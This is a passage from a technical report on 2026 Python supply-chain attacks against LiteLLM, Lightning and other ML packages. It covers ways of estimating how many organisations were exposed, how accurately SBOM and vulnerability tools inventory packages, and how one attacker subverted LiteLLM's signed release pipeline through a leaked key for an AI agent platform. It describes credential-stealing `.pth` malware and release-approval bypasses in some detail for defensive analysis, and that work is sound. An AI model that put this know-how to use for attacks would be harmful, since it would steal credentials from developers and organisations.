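| DataHub's smoke tests | `litellm>=1.0.0` | yes |
| Microsoft's Agent Framework | `litellm<1.82.7` | no |
| Microsoft's Data Formulator | `litellm` | yes |

DataHub, a catalogue for companies' data, appears twice. Its main rule was safe, but the rule for its smoke tests (quick checks that the software starts) was open. Test dependencies deserve as much attention as the product's own, because tests often run on CI machines that hold publishing tokens and cloud credentials.

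Microsoft's Agent Framework had a rule that excluded only the malicious versions and anything newer. The developers almost certainly added it after hearing about the attack, so it isn't evidence that the project was safe on the morning of 24 March.

Sourcegraph's search found no files naming the poisoned litellm versions, but that doesn't show that no repository in its index "had installed the poisoned versions directly", as Sourcegraph concluded. A repository with the rule `litellm>=1.0.0` could have installed 1.82.8 on fifty CI machines without any change to its files. The search would find a match only if a developer had written the bad version number into a file by hand or saved it there with a tool. Because the versions were available for only two and a half hours, one would expect roughly zero matches even if ten thousand projects had installed the malware.

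The search was also weak on lock files, where it had the best chance of finding the malicious release, because a lock file updated during the window would list it. Sourcegraph included Poetry's lock file, `poetry.lock`, but Poetry writes a package's name and version on separate lines, so a search for `litellm==1.82.7` can't match an entry there. The search left out `uv.lock`, uv's equivalent. Developers could also have replaced a bad entry with a safe one before the search, and finding the bad entry would then have required searching past versions of the files.

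Teams that repeat the search on their own code may miss some dependencies if they use the query Sourcegraph recommends running first. Sourcegraph says the query catches unpinned rules as well as open ranges, but the pattern requires a `>` or `~` immediately after the package name. It would find `litellm>=1.0.0` but miss a plain `litellm`, which allows any version. It would also miss `litellm >= 1.0.0`, which has a space after the name, and `litellm[proxy]>=1.0.0`, which includes the proxy's extra dependencies.

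Sourcegraph doesn't report how many repositories it searched or how many of them used LiteLLM, so its results can't be converted into a share. Its named examples show only that some well-known projects had open rules.

Public repositories also overlap little with published packages. Gao and colleagues report that about a third of PyPI packages don't declare where their source code is. About 70% of the packages they found were missing from an earlier study that mapped the PyTorch and TensorFlow ecosystems starting from repositories. Many repositories also never become packages. A count of "projects using PyTorch" can therefore vary several-fold depending on the source, even when private code is left out.

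Public container images would be a better place than dependency files to look for the malicious versions. An image contains the installed packages, so a search can find their exact versions, while a dependency file gives only a rule for which versions are allowed. A public image that contains LiteLLM 1.82.8 is direct evidence that the build machine installed it. The image doesn't show how many machines have started it, and companies keep most of their production images in private registries.

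### Internet scans

A scanner can send requests to addresses across the internet and record which ones respond as a known program would. Wiz reports that Censys used this method to find thousands of publicly accessible copies of Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine. According to Expert Insights, Wiz found in September 2026 that nearly one in ten public LiteLLM instances still accepted the default key.

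These scans count programs that respond at a public address. One company may run several, and some may be decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, so the count can be too high. The larger error is usually an undercount, because the scans miss well-run model servers, which sit behind firewalls.

An internet scan can miss most of the environments that run a program. Wiz found MCP servers, which connect AI models to tools and data, in at least 80% of cloud environments. Only 5% of the environments with these servers had one facing the internet, so an outside scan would have missed the other 95%. Multiplying a count of public LiteLLM or vLLM servers by twenty on this basis would be unsafe, since people deploy different programs in different ways.

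Scans also over-represent careless operators. The one-in-ten figure for default keys covers only servers exposed to the internet, and private servers may be better or worse configured. Scans are little help for libraries such as torch and Lightning, because a training job normally doesn't listen for outside requests.

### Surveys

Surveys can cover laptops, private data centres and small companies that never buy a security product, but they depend on respondents knowing what their systems contain. In Wiz's 2025 survey on security readiness, 87% of respondents said they used AI services, and 25% couldn't see which AI services were running in their environment. Many of the same respondents would be guessing if asked about a transitive Python dependency.

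The wording of the question can also change the answer by tens of percentage points. Orca Security cites a 2025 McKinsey survey that put business use of AI at 78%, while Orca's own scans found that 51.5% of organisations had used AI to build custom applications. A company whose staff only use a chatbot would count as using AI in McKinsey's survey but might not count in Orca's figure.

Developer surveys count people rather than production systems. If 30% of respondents said they used PyTorch, that group could include students, hobbyists and ten employees who work on one system. It could also leave out developers who use transformers every day without thinking about the torch installation it runs on. The PyTorch Foundation, which oversees PyTorch, can cite downloads, contributors and member companies as signs of popularity, but it has no list of the systems that run PyTorch.

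### The missing denominator

Converting any of these percentages into a number of systems requires the total number of production machine-learning systems, and nobody has a list of them. Companies don't have to register the software they run, and many would consider a full list secret.

It isn't clear what a list of production systems should count as one system. A bank that retrains a fraud model every night on one cluster and serves it from 40 containers in three countries could have one system, two, four or 41. The useful unit is the organisation when warning victims, and the set of secrets when replacing stolen credentials.

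The lack of a list also rules out a random sample. Pollsters can calculate a margin of error because they know roughly how they drew respondents from the population. Wiz's hundreds of thousands of environments and Orca's 1,200 organisations are samples of each company's customers. A larger sample would describe those customers more precisely, but it wouldn't make them more typical of everyone else.

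### A range for Lightning

An estimate for the Lightning attack of 30 April 2026 therefore has to start from assumptions. The calculation below estimates how many organisations with Python machine learning in production installed `lightning` afresh that day:

organisations installing = *N* × *s* × *f*

Here *N* is the number of organisations running Python machine learning in production, *s* is the share of them that use the `lightning` package, and *f* is the share of those users that install it afresh on a given day.

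| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *N* | 20,000 | 60,000 | 180,000 | Assumption: a guess, with no count behind it |
| *s* | 3% | 6% | 12% | Assumption: middle value from torch's share and relative downloads |
| *f* | 5% | 20% | 80% | Assumption: a guess about how often teams rebuild |
| Organisations installing that day | 30 | 720 | 17,280 | *N* × *s* × *f* |

Download counts give some support for the middle value of *s*. At the time of the attack, `lightning` had about 7.9 million downloads a month (Snyk, 2026), roughly 9% of torch's 86 million in mid-2026. Applying that 9% to Orca's 63.8% gives about 6%. This assumes that the ratio of downloads matches the ratio of organisations, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The older `pytorch-lightning` had more downloads, 436,296 a day against 311,027 for `lightning`. Counting users of both names would more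 than double the estimate, although the attackers compromised only `lightning`.

The high result is 576 times the low one. Changing one input at a time, while holding the other two at their middle values, shows how much each contributes to the uncertainty.

| Input changed | Lowest result | Highest result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*, share using `lightning` | 360 | 1,440 | 4 |
| *N*, number of organisations | 240 | 2,160 | 9 |
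| *f*, share installing afresh that day | 180 | 2,880 | 16 |

The daily install share, *f*, affects the result most because of the ranges in the first table. If *f* were known to lie between 15% and 30% and *N* were completely uncertain, *N* would matter most. Still, the wide range for *f* seems fair. One team may build an image every few months, while another creates a new environment for every proposed code change, and no scan or survey described here measures how common each habit is.

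#### From a day to the exposure window

An organisation could receive the malware only if it installed Lightning within the window of about two and a quarter hours (9.4% of the day) and its version rules accepted the new release.

Simply multiplying the daily figure by 9.4% would be wrong, because some organisations install many times a day. If an organisation makes *k* installs a day at random times, the chance that at least one falls in the window is 1 − (1 − 0.094)^*k*. That chance is 9.4% with one install a day and 86% with 20. Both figures are probably a little low for the Lightning attack, because the window covered the afternoon in western Europe and the start of the working day in New York.

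The estimate also assumes that 45% of organisations had version rules that accepted the newest version. That figure is the middle of PyPI's estimate for LiteLLM, a different package, and it is based on downloads rather than organisations. In the middle case of 720 organisations, about 30 would have installed the malicious release if each made one install that day (720 × 0.094 × 0.45), and about 280 if each made 20. The full range runs from one organisation, in the low case with one install, to about 6,700, in the high case with 20.

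Snyk's download figure limits the top of the range. In that last case, 17,280 organisations making 20 installs each would produce 345,600 installs a day, more than the 311,027 daily downloads of `lightning` that the log recorded from everyone, including students, researchers and automated tests of open-source projects. Caches could hide some installs from the log, but production users are unlikely to account for all the downloads it did record. If they made half of them, or about nine per organisation each day, the high case would fall to about 4,600 organisations.

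The estimate ranges from one organisation to several thousand. It counts installs of the malicious release, but the malware ran only if the package was then imported. It also excludes universities and individuals with no production system, although their credentials were just as useful to the attackers.

An organisation can count the environments it built on 30 April and use its own count in place of *f*. For the whole population, a sample of CI logs from many companies would narrow the range more than another survey of who uses PyTorch.

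Stolen data can be used to count potentially exposed organisations without knowing how many use a library. According to The Hacker News, CloudSEK has made its dataset from the March campaign searchable by name or domain, and the dataset includes the number of exposed secrets and a confidence label of High or Medium for each organisation. A listing shows potential exposure but doesn't confirm that an organisation was a victim, because CloudSEK worked from the captured files and did not collect evidence from the organisations.

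## Tests of auditing tools: how well they list what is installed

An organisation can check for compromised packages by listing what is installed on its own machines, whereas outside scans and surveys can't settle whether it has any. Most auditing tools first build an inventory, often a software bill of materials (SBOM), which is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. They then compare the inventory with a database of releases known to be vulnerable or malicious. A mistake in either step can make an infected machine look clean.

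### Where an inventory comes from

The quickest method is to read the project's requirement file, usually `requirements.txt`. It lists direct dependencies and their version rules, so the inventory omits transitive dependencies and often lacks exact versions. Some tools fill these gaps by running a resolver, but that shows what pip would install today, and the resolver can't select a malicious release that PyPI has removed. Resolving can also run code on the auditor's machine if pip has to build a source distribution.

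A lock file lists the exact versions, but it is reliable only if the machines install from it. It can also preserve evidence. Snyk got the hash of the malicious Lightning 2.6.3 from a public `poetry.lock` file generated before PyPI quarantined the package, but found no such file for 2.6.2.

Reading the installed environment gives stronger evidence. When pip installs a package, it adds a folder with a name ending in `.dist-info`, which holds the package's name, version and list of files. The commands `pip list`, `pip show` and `pip freeze` read these folders, but each of them starts Python. In an environment that contained LiteLLM 1.82.8, running `pip show litellm` to check for that version would have started the malware through the package's `.pth` file.

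Image scanners avoid this danger because they read the files in an image without starting its software. Two common ones are Syft and Trivy, the scanner through which attackers reached LiteLLM in March 2026. Both scanners look for `.dist-info` folders and operating-system packages. A scan can find several Python environments in one image, whereas `pip list` normally covers only the environment it runs in.

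A build can also record what it installs by running pip with the `--report` option, which writes a file listing each new package's version, download address and hash. This file is the best evidence of what pip fetched at a given time, and it remains useful after the environment no longer exists. It leaves out packages that were already installed or added later.

### One project, five inventories

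Suppose a team's machine-learning project lists only `lightning>=2.5` and `igraph`, a library for analysing networks, in its `requirements.txt`. The team made a lock file in March, but its build script installs from `requirements.txt` instead. The build starts from a vendor's image that already contains `torch`, and it runs at 14:00 UTC on 30 April 2026, while the malicious Lightning releases are available. The team has also copied some model code from another project. Later, a researcher installs `umap-learn` from a notebook in the running container.

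| Component in the running container | Requirement file | Lock file | `pip list` in the container | Image scan | Build report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `lightning` 2.6.3 | 2.5 or later | 2.6.1 | 2.6.3 | 2.6.3 | 2.6.3 |
| `pytorch-lightning` 2.6.1 | no | 2.6.1 | 2.6.1 | 2.6.1 | 2.6.1 |
| `torch` from the base image | no | yes, but perhaps another version | yes | yes | no |
| `igraph` | yes, without a version | yes | yes | yes | yes |
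| libxml2, a C library inside `igraph` | no | no | no | only if the scanner recognises it | no |
| Copied model code | no | no | no | no | no |
| `umap-learn` from the notebook | no | no | yes | no | no |

The lock file looks complete and lists a safe version of Lightning, so a team that audited it would wrongly conclude that the container was clean. The image scan finds the malicious version but misses `umap-learn`, because the notebook changed the running container but not the stored image.

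The results also depend on the date of the check. If the team rebuilt everything in May with Lightning 2.6.1, a clean version, and deleted the old image, `pip list` and an image scan would both find 2.6.1. Only the build report from 30 April would still show 2.6.3.

### How accurate the tools are on Python projects

*Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) describes two ways to test SBOM generators. Researchers can write small synthetic projects to check particular abilities, or they can work out the true contents of real projects. Real projects give a better idea of how often tools fail in practice.

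Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, tested four tools on 200 Python repositories drawn at random from 1,000 popular ones. They installed each project's dependencies in a fresh environment with pip and used `pip freeze` to get the list a perfect tool would produce. The table gives averages across repositories. The fourth column is a rough estimate, calculated by multiplying the share of packages found by the share of those with the right version.

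| Tool | Installed packages it found | Found packages with the right version | Installed packages found with the right version (estimate) | Share of its list that pip had installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 66.4% | 69.8% | 46% | 44.4% |
| GitHub's SBOM tool | 57.3% | 21.6% | 12% | 33.7% |
| Syft | 34.1% | 31.0% | 11% | 13.2% |
| Trivy | 32.3% | 27.4% | 9% | 20.3% |

An inventory must list a package's correct name and version to detect a compromise. Based on these figures, the best tool would list both correctly for fewer than half of the installed packages, and the others for about one in ten.

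Much of the problem comes from the input. GitHub's SBOMs for Python projects contained 9,575 packages without a version. Developers had listed 62% of these packages in `requirements.txt` without a version constraint. The other 38% weren't in that file.

The results apply to scans of source repositories, not finished images, where the `.dist-info` folders supply exact versions. Some of the extra packages on the tools' lists were probably real dependencies that the researchers' installation didn't fetch, such as tools for running tests.

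#### What a lock file changes

Auditing tools list a project's packages more completely when it has a lock file. In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) ran Syft and Trivy on gym, OpenAI's library for reinforcement learning. Its `requirements.txt` lists 15 packages, but both tools found only the five with an exact version and ignored those with rules such as `>=`. After the researchers generated a lock file, both tools listed the same 32 packages.

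That failure may depend on a tool's version or settings. Cofano, Benedetti and Dell'Amico (2024), in *SBOM Generation Tools in the Python Ecosystem*, reported that every tool they analysed, including Trivy, could get direct dependencies from `requirements.txt`. They agreed that tools that read only such files miss transitive dependencies when there is no lock file.

Zhou and colleagues then tested 65 Python lock files, and Syft and Trivy both found all 1,997 packages with the right versions. The researchers took the correct answers from the lock files themselves, so the perfect score shows that the tools can read a lock file but not that any system matched one. In the invented project, both tools would have read the lock file perfectly and still reported the wrong version of Lightning.

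Many projects have no lock file to read. Zhou and colleagues collected 243 Python repositories that used the package manager Poetry, and only 23 had a lock file in the main folder. They tried to generate lock files automatically for the other 220 and succeeded for 42. They blamed the variety of Python build tools, and expected that choosing a suitable tool for each project would fix many of the failures. The same approach worked in 96% of cases for Rust's package manager.

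#### When tools disagree

Two tools can give very different lists for the same project. In the test by Bhuiyan and colleagues, 57.9% of the Python packages listed by either GitHub's or Microsoft's tool appeared on both lists. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found only 32.83% agreement on Python packages between the generators cdxgen and gh-sbom, even though it rated both as strong. An organisation that switches generators may therefore see packages appear or vanish on its list even though its software has not changed.

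Some of the disagreement is about what an SBOM should include. The same study scored another tool, ScanCode, at 0% for package detection and attributed this to the lack of a well-defined scope. An SBOM could reasonably list everything the source code mentions or everything on the server, but only the second list can help find an infected server.

#### The effect on vulnerability reports

Errors in an inventory carry over into the search for known vulnerabilities. For *The Impact of SBOM Generators on Vulnerability Assessment in Python*, Benedetti, Cofano and colleagues (2024) installed 1,000 packages from PyPI, including their optional dependencies. They ran pip-audit, which looks up known vulnerabilities, on the resulting lists of versions to get a reference set. They then made SBOMs of the same packages with five existing generators and one of their own, PIP-sbom, and scanned these SBOMs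 with Grype.

| Generator | False alarms | Missed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-sbom | 47 | 3 |
| ORT | 449 | 10 |
| Trivy | 893 | 21 |
| Syft | 926 | 21 |
| cdxgen | 978 | 5 |
| gh-sbom | 2,793 | 29 |

On average, 75% of the dependencies listed in the SBOMs were never installed by pip. Many came from repository files that pip doesn't use. Some of the other false alarms were the same vulnerability under a different identifier. Another problem with the generator gh-sbom is that it describes the latest code in a repository rather than the release under test.

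The study also reports averages that seem inconsistent with these totals. For example, cdxgen missed only five vulnerabilities, but its average recall (the share of real vulnerabilities found) was 21%. The average probably counted packages with no vulnerabilities as zeros, which would make the totals the better measure.

PIP-sbom did much better than the other tools because it selects packages the way pip does. The comparison favours it, since pip also produced the reference installations, but those installations are the right standard for anyone who wants to know what pip installed on a machine.

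A false alarm in this study could still be a real exposure after a compromise, because developers' CI machines may install testing tools that the package's users never install.

### How tools match a list to advisories

Pip-audit takes a list of packages from an installed environment or a requirement file. Scanners such as Grype and Trivy can start from an SBOM. The matching then works in roughly the same way:

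1. Put the package name into a standard form. PyPI treats capital and small letters as the same, and also hyphens, underscores and dots.
2. Look up the advisories for that name in the right package system, because a package on npm may have the same name as an unrelated one on PyPI.
3. Check whether the installed version is in the advisory's list or range of affected versions.

A tool that doesn't standardize package names can miss a match. Zhou and colleagues found that Syft kept the name `typing_extensions` from a requirement file, while Trivy changed it to `typing-extensions`. PyPI treats these as the same package, but an exact text comparison wouldn't.

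The last step, looking up known vulnerabilities, requires each package's version. Bhuiyan and colleagues searched the OSV database for `setuptools`, a packaging library, and found two vulnerabilities when they specified version 77.0.3 but six when they gave no version. Likewise, a search for `lightning` without a version would return the malware record for every user, including those on clean releases.

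A scanner also can't match a package to an advisory until somebody has published one. In June 2026, attackers put malicious code into five PyPI packages. According to GitLab's timeline (2026), PyPI's security team received a report of all the packages at 16:01 UTC on 7 June, and GitLab added advisories to its database at 03:15 the next morning. During those 11 hours, a scanner that relied on GitLab's database would not have flagged the packages. In the first hours of an incident, it is safer to take the package names and versions from the announcement and search for them directly. Old inventories are worth keeping because a team can check them again when an advisory appears.

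### Two package names for Lightning

The attackers compromised only `lightning`, but several databases list `pytorch-lightning` instead because they copied the maintainers' advisory. Snyk's entry names the right package but uses the advisory's CVE number, CVE-2026-44484. The advisory entered GitHub's database on 7 May, according to GCVE's *GHSA-W37P-236H-PFX3* (2026), and CERT-Renater (2026), the security team of the French research network, passed it on to universities the same day.

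| Record | Package it lists | Versions it lists |
|---|---|---|
| OSV's malware record (30 April) | `lightning` | 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 |
| Snyk | `lightning` | 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 |
| CERT-Renater's copy of the GitHub advisory | `pytorch-lightning` | 2.6.2 and later |
| GitLab's entry for CVE-2026-44484 | `pytorch-lightning` | 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 |
| PYSEC-2026-508, also in OSV (29 June) | `pytorch-lightning` | 2.6.3 |

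A scanner that used only the last three records would miss `lightning` 2.6.3 and could give a falsely reassuring result. Costa notes that `lightning` depends on `pytorch-lightning`, so an infected environment would probably also contain `pytorch-lightning` 2.6.1, the version the maintainers' advisory recommends.

The range "2.6.2 and later" can cause the opposite error, flagging every future clean release of `pytorch-lightning` until someone corrects the record.

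OSV's June record comes from the Python Packaging Authority's advisory database. That database has a second record, PYSEC-2026-3973, which Corgea links to and which is stored in the folder for `lightning`. Tools that use the database may therefore detect the infection now even if they missed it at first.

GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Lightning package* includes a malware entry under the correct package name, `lightning`, but its text describes an attack on 19 May through an npm account and recommends clearing the npm cache. The text seems to belong to another incident. An engineer who had never used npm might dismiss the alert as a mistake.

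Until the records agree, operators need to search for both package names and read the package field of any match. The CVE number doesn't distinguish the packages, because databases attach it to both.

### Compiled libraries inside wheels

A wheel can contain compiled libraries from other projects, and its Python metadata normally doesn't name them. In *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) found such libraries in 1,878 of the 100,000 most popular PyPI packages. Through dependencies, these packages affect 28% of PyPI.

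The copy of libxml2 in `igraph` shows how this happens. The project builds its Linux wheel in a container based on Red Hat's system and installs libxml2 there. A packaging tool called auditwheel then copies the library into the wheel, so that `igraph` will work on machines that lack it, and renames the file `libxml2-3998bec4.so.2.9.1`. If somebody installs the wheel on Debian, another version of Linux, Debian's package manager has no record of this copy and won't update it. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the copy had a known vulnerability.

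Finding a library file and its version number still isn't enough to determine whether it is vulnerable, because Red Hat and Debian often patch an old version without changing its main version number. One copy of libxml2 2.9.1 can therefore be vulnerable while another is not.

The researchers' tool, PyXSieve, works out where each copy came from. Auditwheel alters some of the information in a library file but leaves the program code untouched. PyXSieve computes a hash of the untouched part and looks it up in a database of libraries from past Linux packages. If it finds no match, it treats the library as compiled from source by the package's developers and gets the version from the library itself, usually by calling a function that returns it. PyXSieve identified the origin of 73.4% of the copies, and 94.9% for libraries with at least one known vulnerability.

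On a set of 217 library files, at most 32.9% of the vulnerabilities that four existing tools reported were real, compared with 100% for PyXSieve. The test somewhat favoured PyXSieve, because its own hash lookup supplied the correct answers for 188 of the files. In manual checks of 97 other libraries that had no hash match, PyXSieve got the origin and version right every time.

Current Linux wheels of `torch` on PyPI get many of NVIDIA's GPU libraries from separate packages, which an ordinary inventory can list. Other builds include them in the wheel itself. Alexopoulos and colleagues counted only libraries that Linux distributions also supply, so their figures may leave out some GPU software.

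#### SBOMs inside packages

Since 2025, developers who build a wheel have had a standard place to record what they put into it. *PEP 770* (Larson, 2025) allows a wheel to carry one or more SBOMs in a folder called `.dist-info/sboms/`. The proposal was accepted on 11 April 2025 and has the status "Final".

At least one build tool, maturin, can already write an SBOM of all the Rust dependencies in the Python packages it builds. When it copies system libraries into a Linux wheel, it can also query the system's package manager and record which packages supplied them. PyXSieve has to reconstruct this information from hashes.

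PEP 770 doesn't require anyone to include an SBOM, and wheels that predate it have none in the standard folder. An SBOM is also useful only if the scanner reads that folder. The format helps with libraries that developers previously had no way to declare, but it can't be relied on to reveal code that somebody wants to hide. Whoever builds the wheel decides what the SBOM lists, so an attacker with a stolen publishing token can add a credential stealer and leave it out.

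### Copied code, base images and separate environments

Machine-learning teams often copy a model's source code from a research repository into their own. The copy has no package name or version, so tools that match packages against security advisories can't find it. The `transformers` library can also download Python code along with a model and run it if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. That code isn't a package either, so it won't appear in `pip list`.

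A scan of the finished image finds packages from the base image, which a scan of the repository can miss. But the finished image doesn't show everything that ran during the build. Engineers often compile software in a temporary image and copy only the results into the finished one. A malicious package in the temporary image could steal the build server's credentials and leave no trace in the finished image.

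Notebooks make it easy to change an environment without changing any project file. A researcher can run `!pip install umap-learn` in a cell, and the package stays installed until the container stops. A scan of the running container will find it, but a scan of the image or the repository won't.

Development tools can install their own Python environments. The editor plug-in that infected the FutureSearch engineer's laptop did this, so an inventory of his project would have missed the malware. To find packages in these environments, an operator has to search the whole disk for `.dist-info` folders, including home folders and the caches of tools such as uv.

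### Packages that never run

An inventory also lists much software that a system doesn't need. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022) measured unnecessary content, or bloat, in 15 machine-learning containers. Bloat made up more than half of the content in 13 of them. The highest share was 80%, in a container for tuning the language model BERT with PyTorch, and the lowest was 36%, in one for training an image model with TensorFlow. These containers are several years old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

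Vulnerability scanners produce many irrelevant warnings about code that a project never uses. Zhou and colleagues manually checked 113 warnings from Grype and Trivy in 16 repositories and confirmed only nine. The two scanners had agreed almost perfectly, so their agreement did not show that the warnings were relevant. In the four Python projects, four of 28 warnings were correct. In most of the other cases, the project included the vulnerable package but never used the vulnerable part.

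Reachability analysis, which checks whether a program calls the vulnerable function, cut the 113 warnings to 42 and kept all nine confirmed ones. It suits vulnerabilities because an attacker normally has to make the program run the faulty code. Malicious code may run without the program calling it, so the same analysis can wrongly clear a compromised package. The location of the malicious code determines what an operator needs to rule out.

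| Location of the malicious code | Is "we never call that function" enough? | Is "we never import the package" enough? | Is "we never installed it" enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a function (Ultralytics) | yes | yes | yes |
| At the top level of the package (Lightning) | no | yes | yes |
| In a `.pth` file (LiteLLM 1.82.8) | no | no | yes |
| In the `setup.py` of a source distribution | no | no | only if pip didn't build it either |

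#### LiteLLM and mistralai

The company behind LiteLLM used this kind of reasoning in May 2026, after attackers compromised version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, Mistral's Python client. LiteLLM can send requests to Mistral, so its users had reason to worry. The company replied that LiteLLM does not install or import `mistralai`. LiteLLM contacts Mistral's service through `httpx`, a general library for web requests. The malware ran only when `mistralai` was imported, so LiteLLM's own code could not have started it.

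That argument is sound for LiteLLM itself, but the company went too far in also writing that the attack had put no LiteLLM user's credentials at risk. If a user runs LiteLLM in the same environment as their own application, and that application imports `mistralai` 2.4.6, the malware could read any LiteLLM keys stored in the application's environment variables. The company does allow for this case in its notice, where it tells anyone who installed the bad version separately to follow Mistral's guidance immediately.

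It can be hard to prove that nothing imports a package. Searching a team's own code isn't enough, because other libraries may import the package. Many Python libraries try to import an optional package and carry on if it is missing, so installing a package for one purpose can cause an unrelated library to load it. A team can run its program in a clean copy of the environment with Python's `-X importtime` option, which prints every module the program loads. One run covers only what the program did that time, so a package that loads when a user picks a particular model provider might not appear.

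A `.pth` file can run code whenever Python starts, even if nothing imports the package that installed it. In June 2026, somebody with maintainer access to `mflux-streamlit` published two malicious versions after a series of clean ones. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mflux-Streamlit package* (2026), versions 0.0.3 and 0.0.4 contained a `.pth` file that ran a credential stealer this way. A team could have installed the package for a quick trial, never used it again, and still run the stealer each time it started a training job in that environment.

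If `mistralai` 2.4.6 had contained such a file, only the first half of LiteLLM's argument, that it doesn't install the package, would have helped. To rely on that, an operator needs an inventory of every environment on the machine, made while the malicious version could still have been installed.

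## Signatures, build records and source comparison: whether a release is what it claims to be

An inventory can show that a machine has LiteLLM 1.107.0, but not whether that release is the one LiteLLM's developers meant to publish. On the morning of 21 October 2026, the release was only minutes old, so no advisory could have covered it yet. Hashes, signatures and build records exist partly for this situation, but most of them would have looked fine because an attacker had taken control of LiteLLM's official release pipeline, which built, signed and published the malicious version like any other.

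### What each check proves

If a downloaded wheel matches the hash in a lock file, it is the same file that the team locked. That rules out a later swap, but a malicious file will also match if that is what the team locked. A new release has no earlier hash to compare with, and PyPI lists only the hash of whatever somebody uploaded. Container images also have hashes, called digests. A team that requests an image by its digest always gets the same image, whereas a tag such as `latest` moves to a new image with every release.

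A signature shows that whoever signed a file held a particular secret key, but not whether the right person used the key or whether the software was safe. PyPI used to host signatures made with PGP, an older encryption system, but PyPI (2024) reviewed them and found many that neither its staff nor users could verify.

With Trusted Publishing, a project does not need to store a long-lived token for its uploads to PyPI. Instead, it registers a repository and a workflow file with PyPI. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues a short-lived, signed statement identifying it. PyPI compares the statement with the registration and, if they match, gives the workflow an upload token that expires within minutes. This check identifies the workflow that uploaded the file, but not who edited the workflow or where it got the code.

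An attestation is a signed record of where a release came from, and anyone can check it. *Attestations* (2024), by Trail of Bits, the security company that helped build the PyPI feature, explains that attestations rely on Sigstore, a public signing service that accepts a workflow's identity in place of a stored key. The signature goes into a public log, and PyPI rejects any attestation it can't verify at upload.

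How much an attestation proves depends on its type. The most detailed type is SLSA provenance, named after a framework for securing builds. According to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, it can include the source repository and commit, details of the workflow, how the workflow built the file, and the date of the log entry. The usual PyPI attestation proves less. In a GitHub discussion started by William Woodruff (woodruffw), another maintainer, webknjaz, pointed out that the standard publishing action signs whatever it uploads, even a file that the workflow downloaded from somewhere else. Such an attestation therefore links a file to the workflow that uploaded it, but to source code only if that workflow built the file from its own repository.

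None of this protects users unless somebody checks it. *PEP 740*, Python's standard for attestations, makes no recommendation on whether installers such as pip should verify them, so users can't assume that an ordinary `pip install` verifies them.

If a build is reproducible, anyone who builds the same source with the same tools gets a byte-for-byte identical file, and can therefore confirm that a published wheel came from the published source. A cruder but much easier check is to unpack the package and look for files or lines that aren't in the public repository.

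### How an attacker released LiteLLM 1.107.0

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after the March attack. Dholakia, in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, listed Trusted Publishing, isolated environments for security scans, a separate repository for releases, immutable Docker version tags, and signed container images. SLSA provenance was planned but not yet in place. The new pipeline produced its first clean release, 1.83.0, by 30 March.

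*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to a mistake on 27 May, when a configuration file containing a master key was committed to one of the company's public repositories. The key gave access to LiteLLM's own copy of its Agent Platform, an experimental tool through which AI agents propose code changes. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but they never revoked the master key.

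On 10 October the attacker used it. The platform held a GitHub token so that its agents could submit their proposals. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had restricted its permissions. GitHub treats such a token as having already passed two-factor authentication, so the attacker didn't need a second factor.

The attacker used the owner's access to add workflows to internal repositories. These workflows copied out the secrets available to CI, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain Attack*, independently found that secret-stealing workflows had run in LiteLLM's repository 11 days before the bad release, which fits the 10 October date. LiteLLM first suggested in its updates that a token had leaked through the logs of an exposed server. Jensen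 and Wang say that those updates were partly wrong or incomplete and that their account replaces them.

The attacker then proposed a change to the repository that publishes releases so that it would fetch LiteLLM's code from a malicious repository. When the attacker couldn't get the necessary approval, they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and pushed the change anyway.

Publishing also needed human approval. Normally one engineer starts a release and a special account, which works only on a physical device in LiteLLM's office, approves it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to get bug fixes out faster, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The stricter rule might not have stopped the attacker, who could have used the owner's token to remove it. Jensen and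 Wang think the attacker used separate identities to leave a less conspicuous trail in the audit logs.

#### Where the release went

*LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the incident, lists the exposure window for each place users could download the release from.

| Source | What was affected | Available on 21 October (UTC) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | all seven wheels of 1.107.0 | 11:39:51 to 13:23 | 1 h 43 min |
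| GitHub's container registry | three images, each under four tags | 11:46:56 to 13:51 | 2 h 4 min |
| Docker Hub | one image under four tags | 11:46:56 to 14:20 | 2 h 33 min |

The four tags were `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable`. The protection against altered Docker tags didn't help with the last three, which are meant to be reassigned to newer images. LiteLLM learned of the attack shortly before 13:00. Docker Hub took longest to clean because the company had to wake the people with access to it.

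Like the malware in LiteLLM 1.82.8, the October malware ran whenever Python started. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026), an analysis for the security company SafeDep, describes three added files. One was a 12-byte `.pth` file that loaded another, `cook.py`, which stole SSH keys, cloud credentials, browser passwords and the model-provider keys stored in a LiteLLM proxy's database. The third file, `sitecustomize.py`, started a background program that reran the stealer every hour and could fetch and run further code. According to Park, this backdoor worked only on Linux and macOS, but the stealer also ran on Windows.

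Wiz put the number of malicious downloads at about 49,000, using ClickPy, a service that summarises PyPI's log. At LiteLLM's December rate of 26.6 million downloads a week, PyPI would have served about 270,000 copies of the library, across all versions, during the window, so about 18% would have been malicious. PyPI's estimate for March was 40 to 50%. More teams may have pinned LiteLLM after the first attack, but the difference could also come from the time of day (4:40 a.m. in California), growth in traffic between October and December, or the way Wiz counted.

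### What the source comparison found

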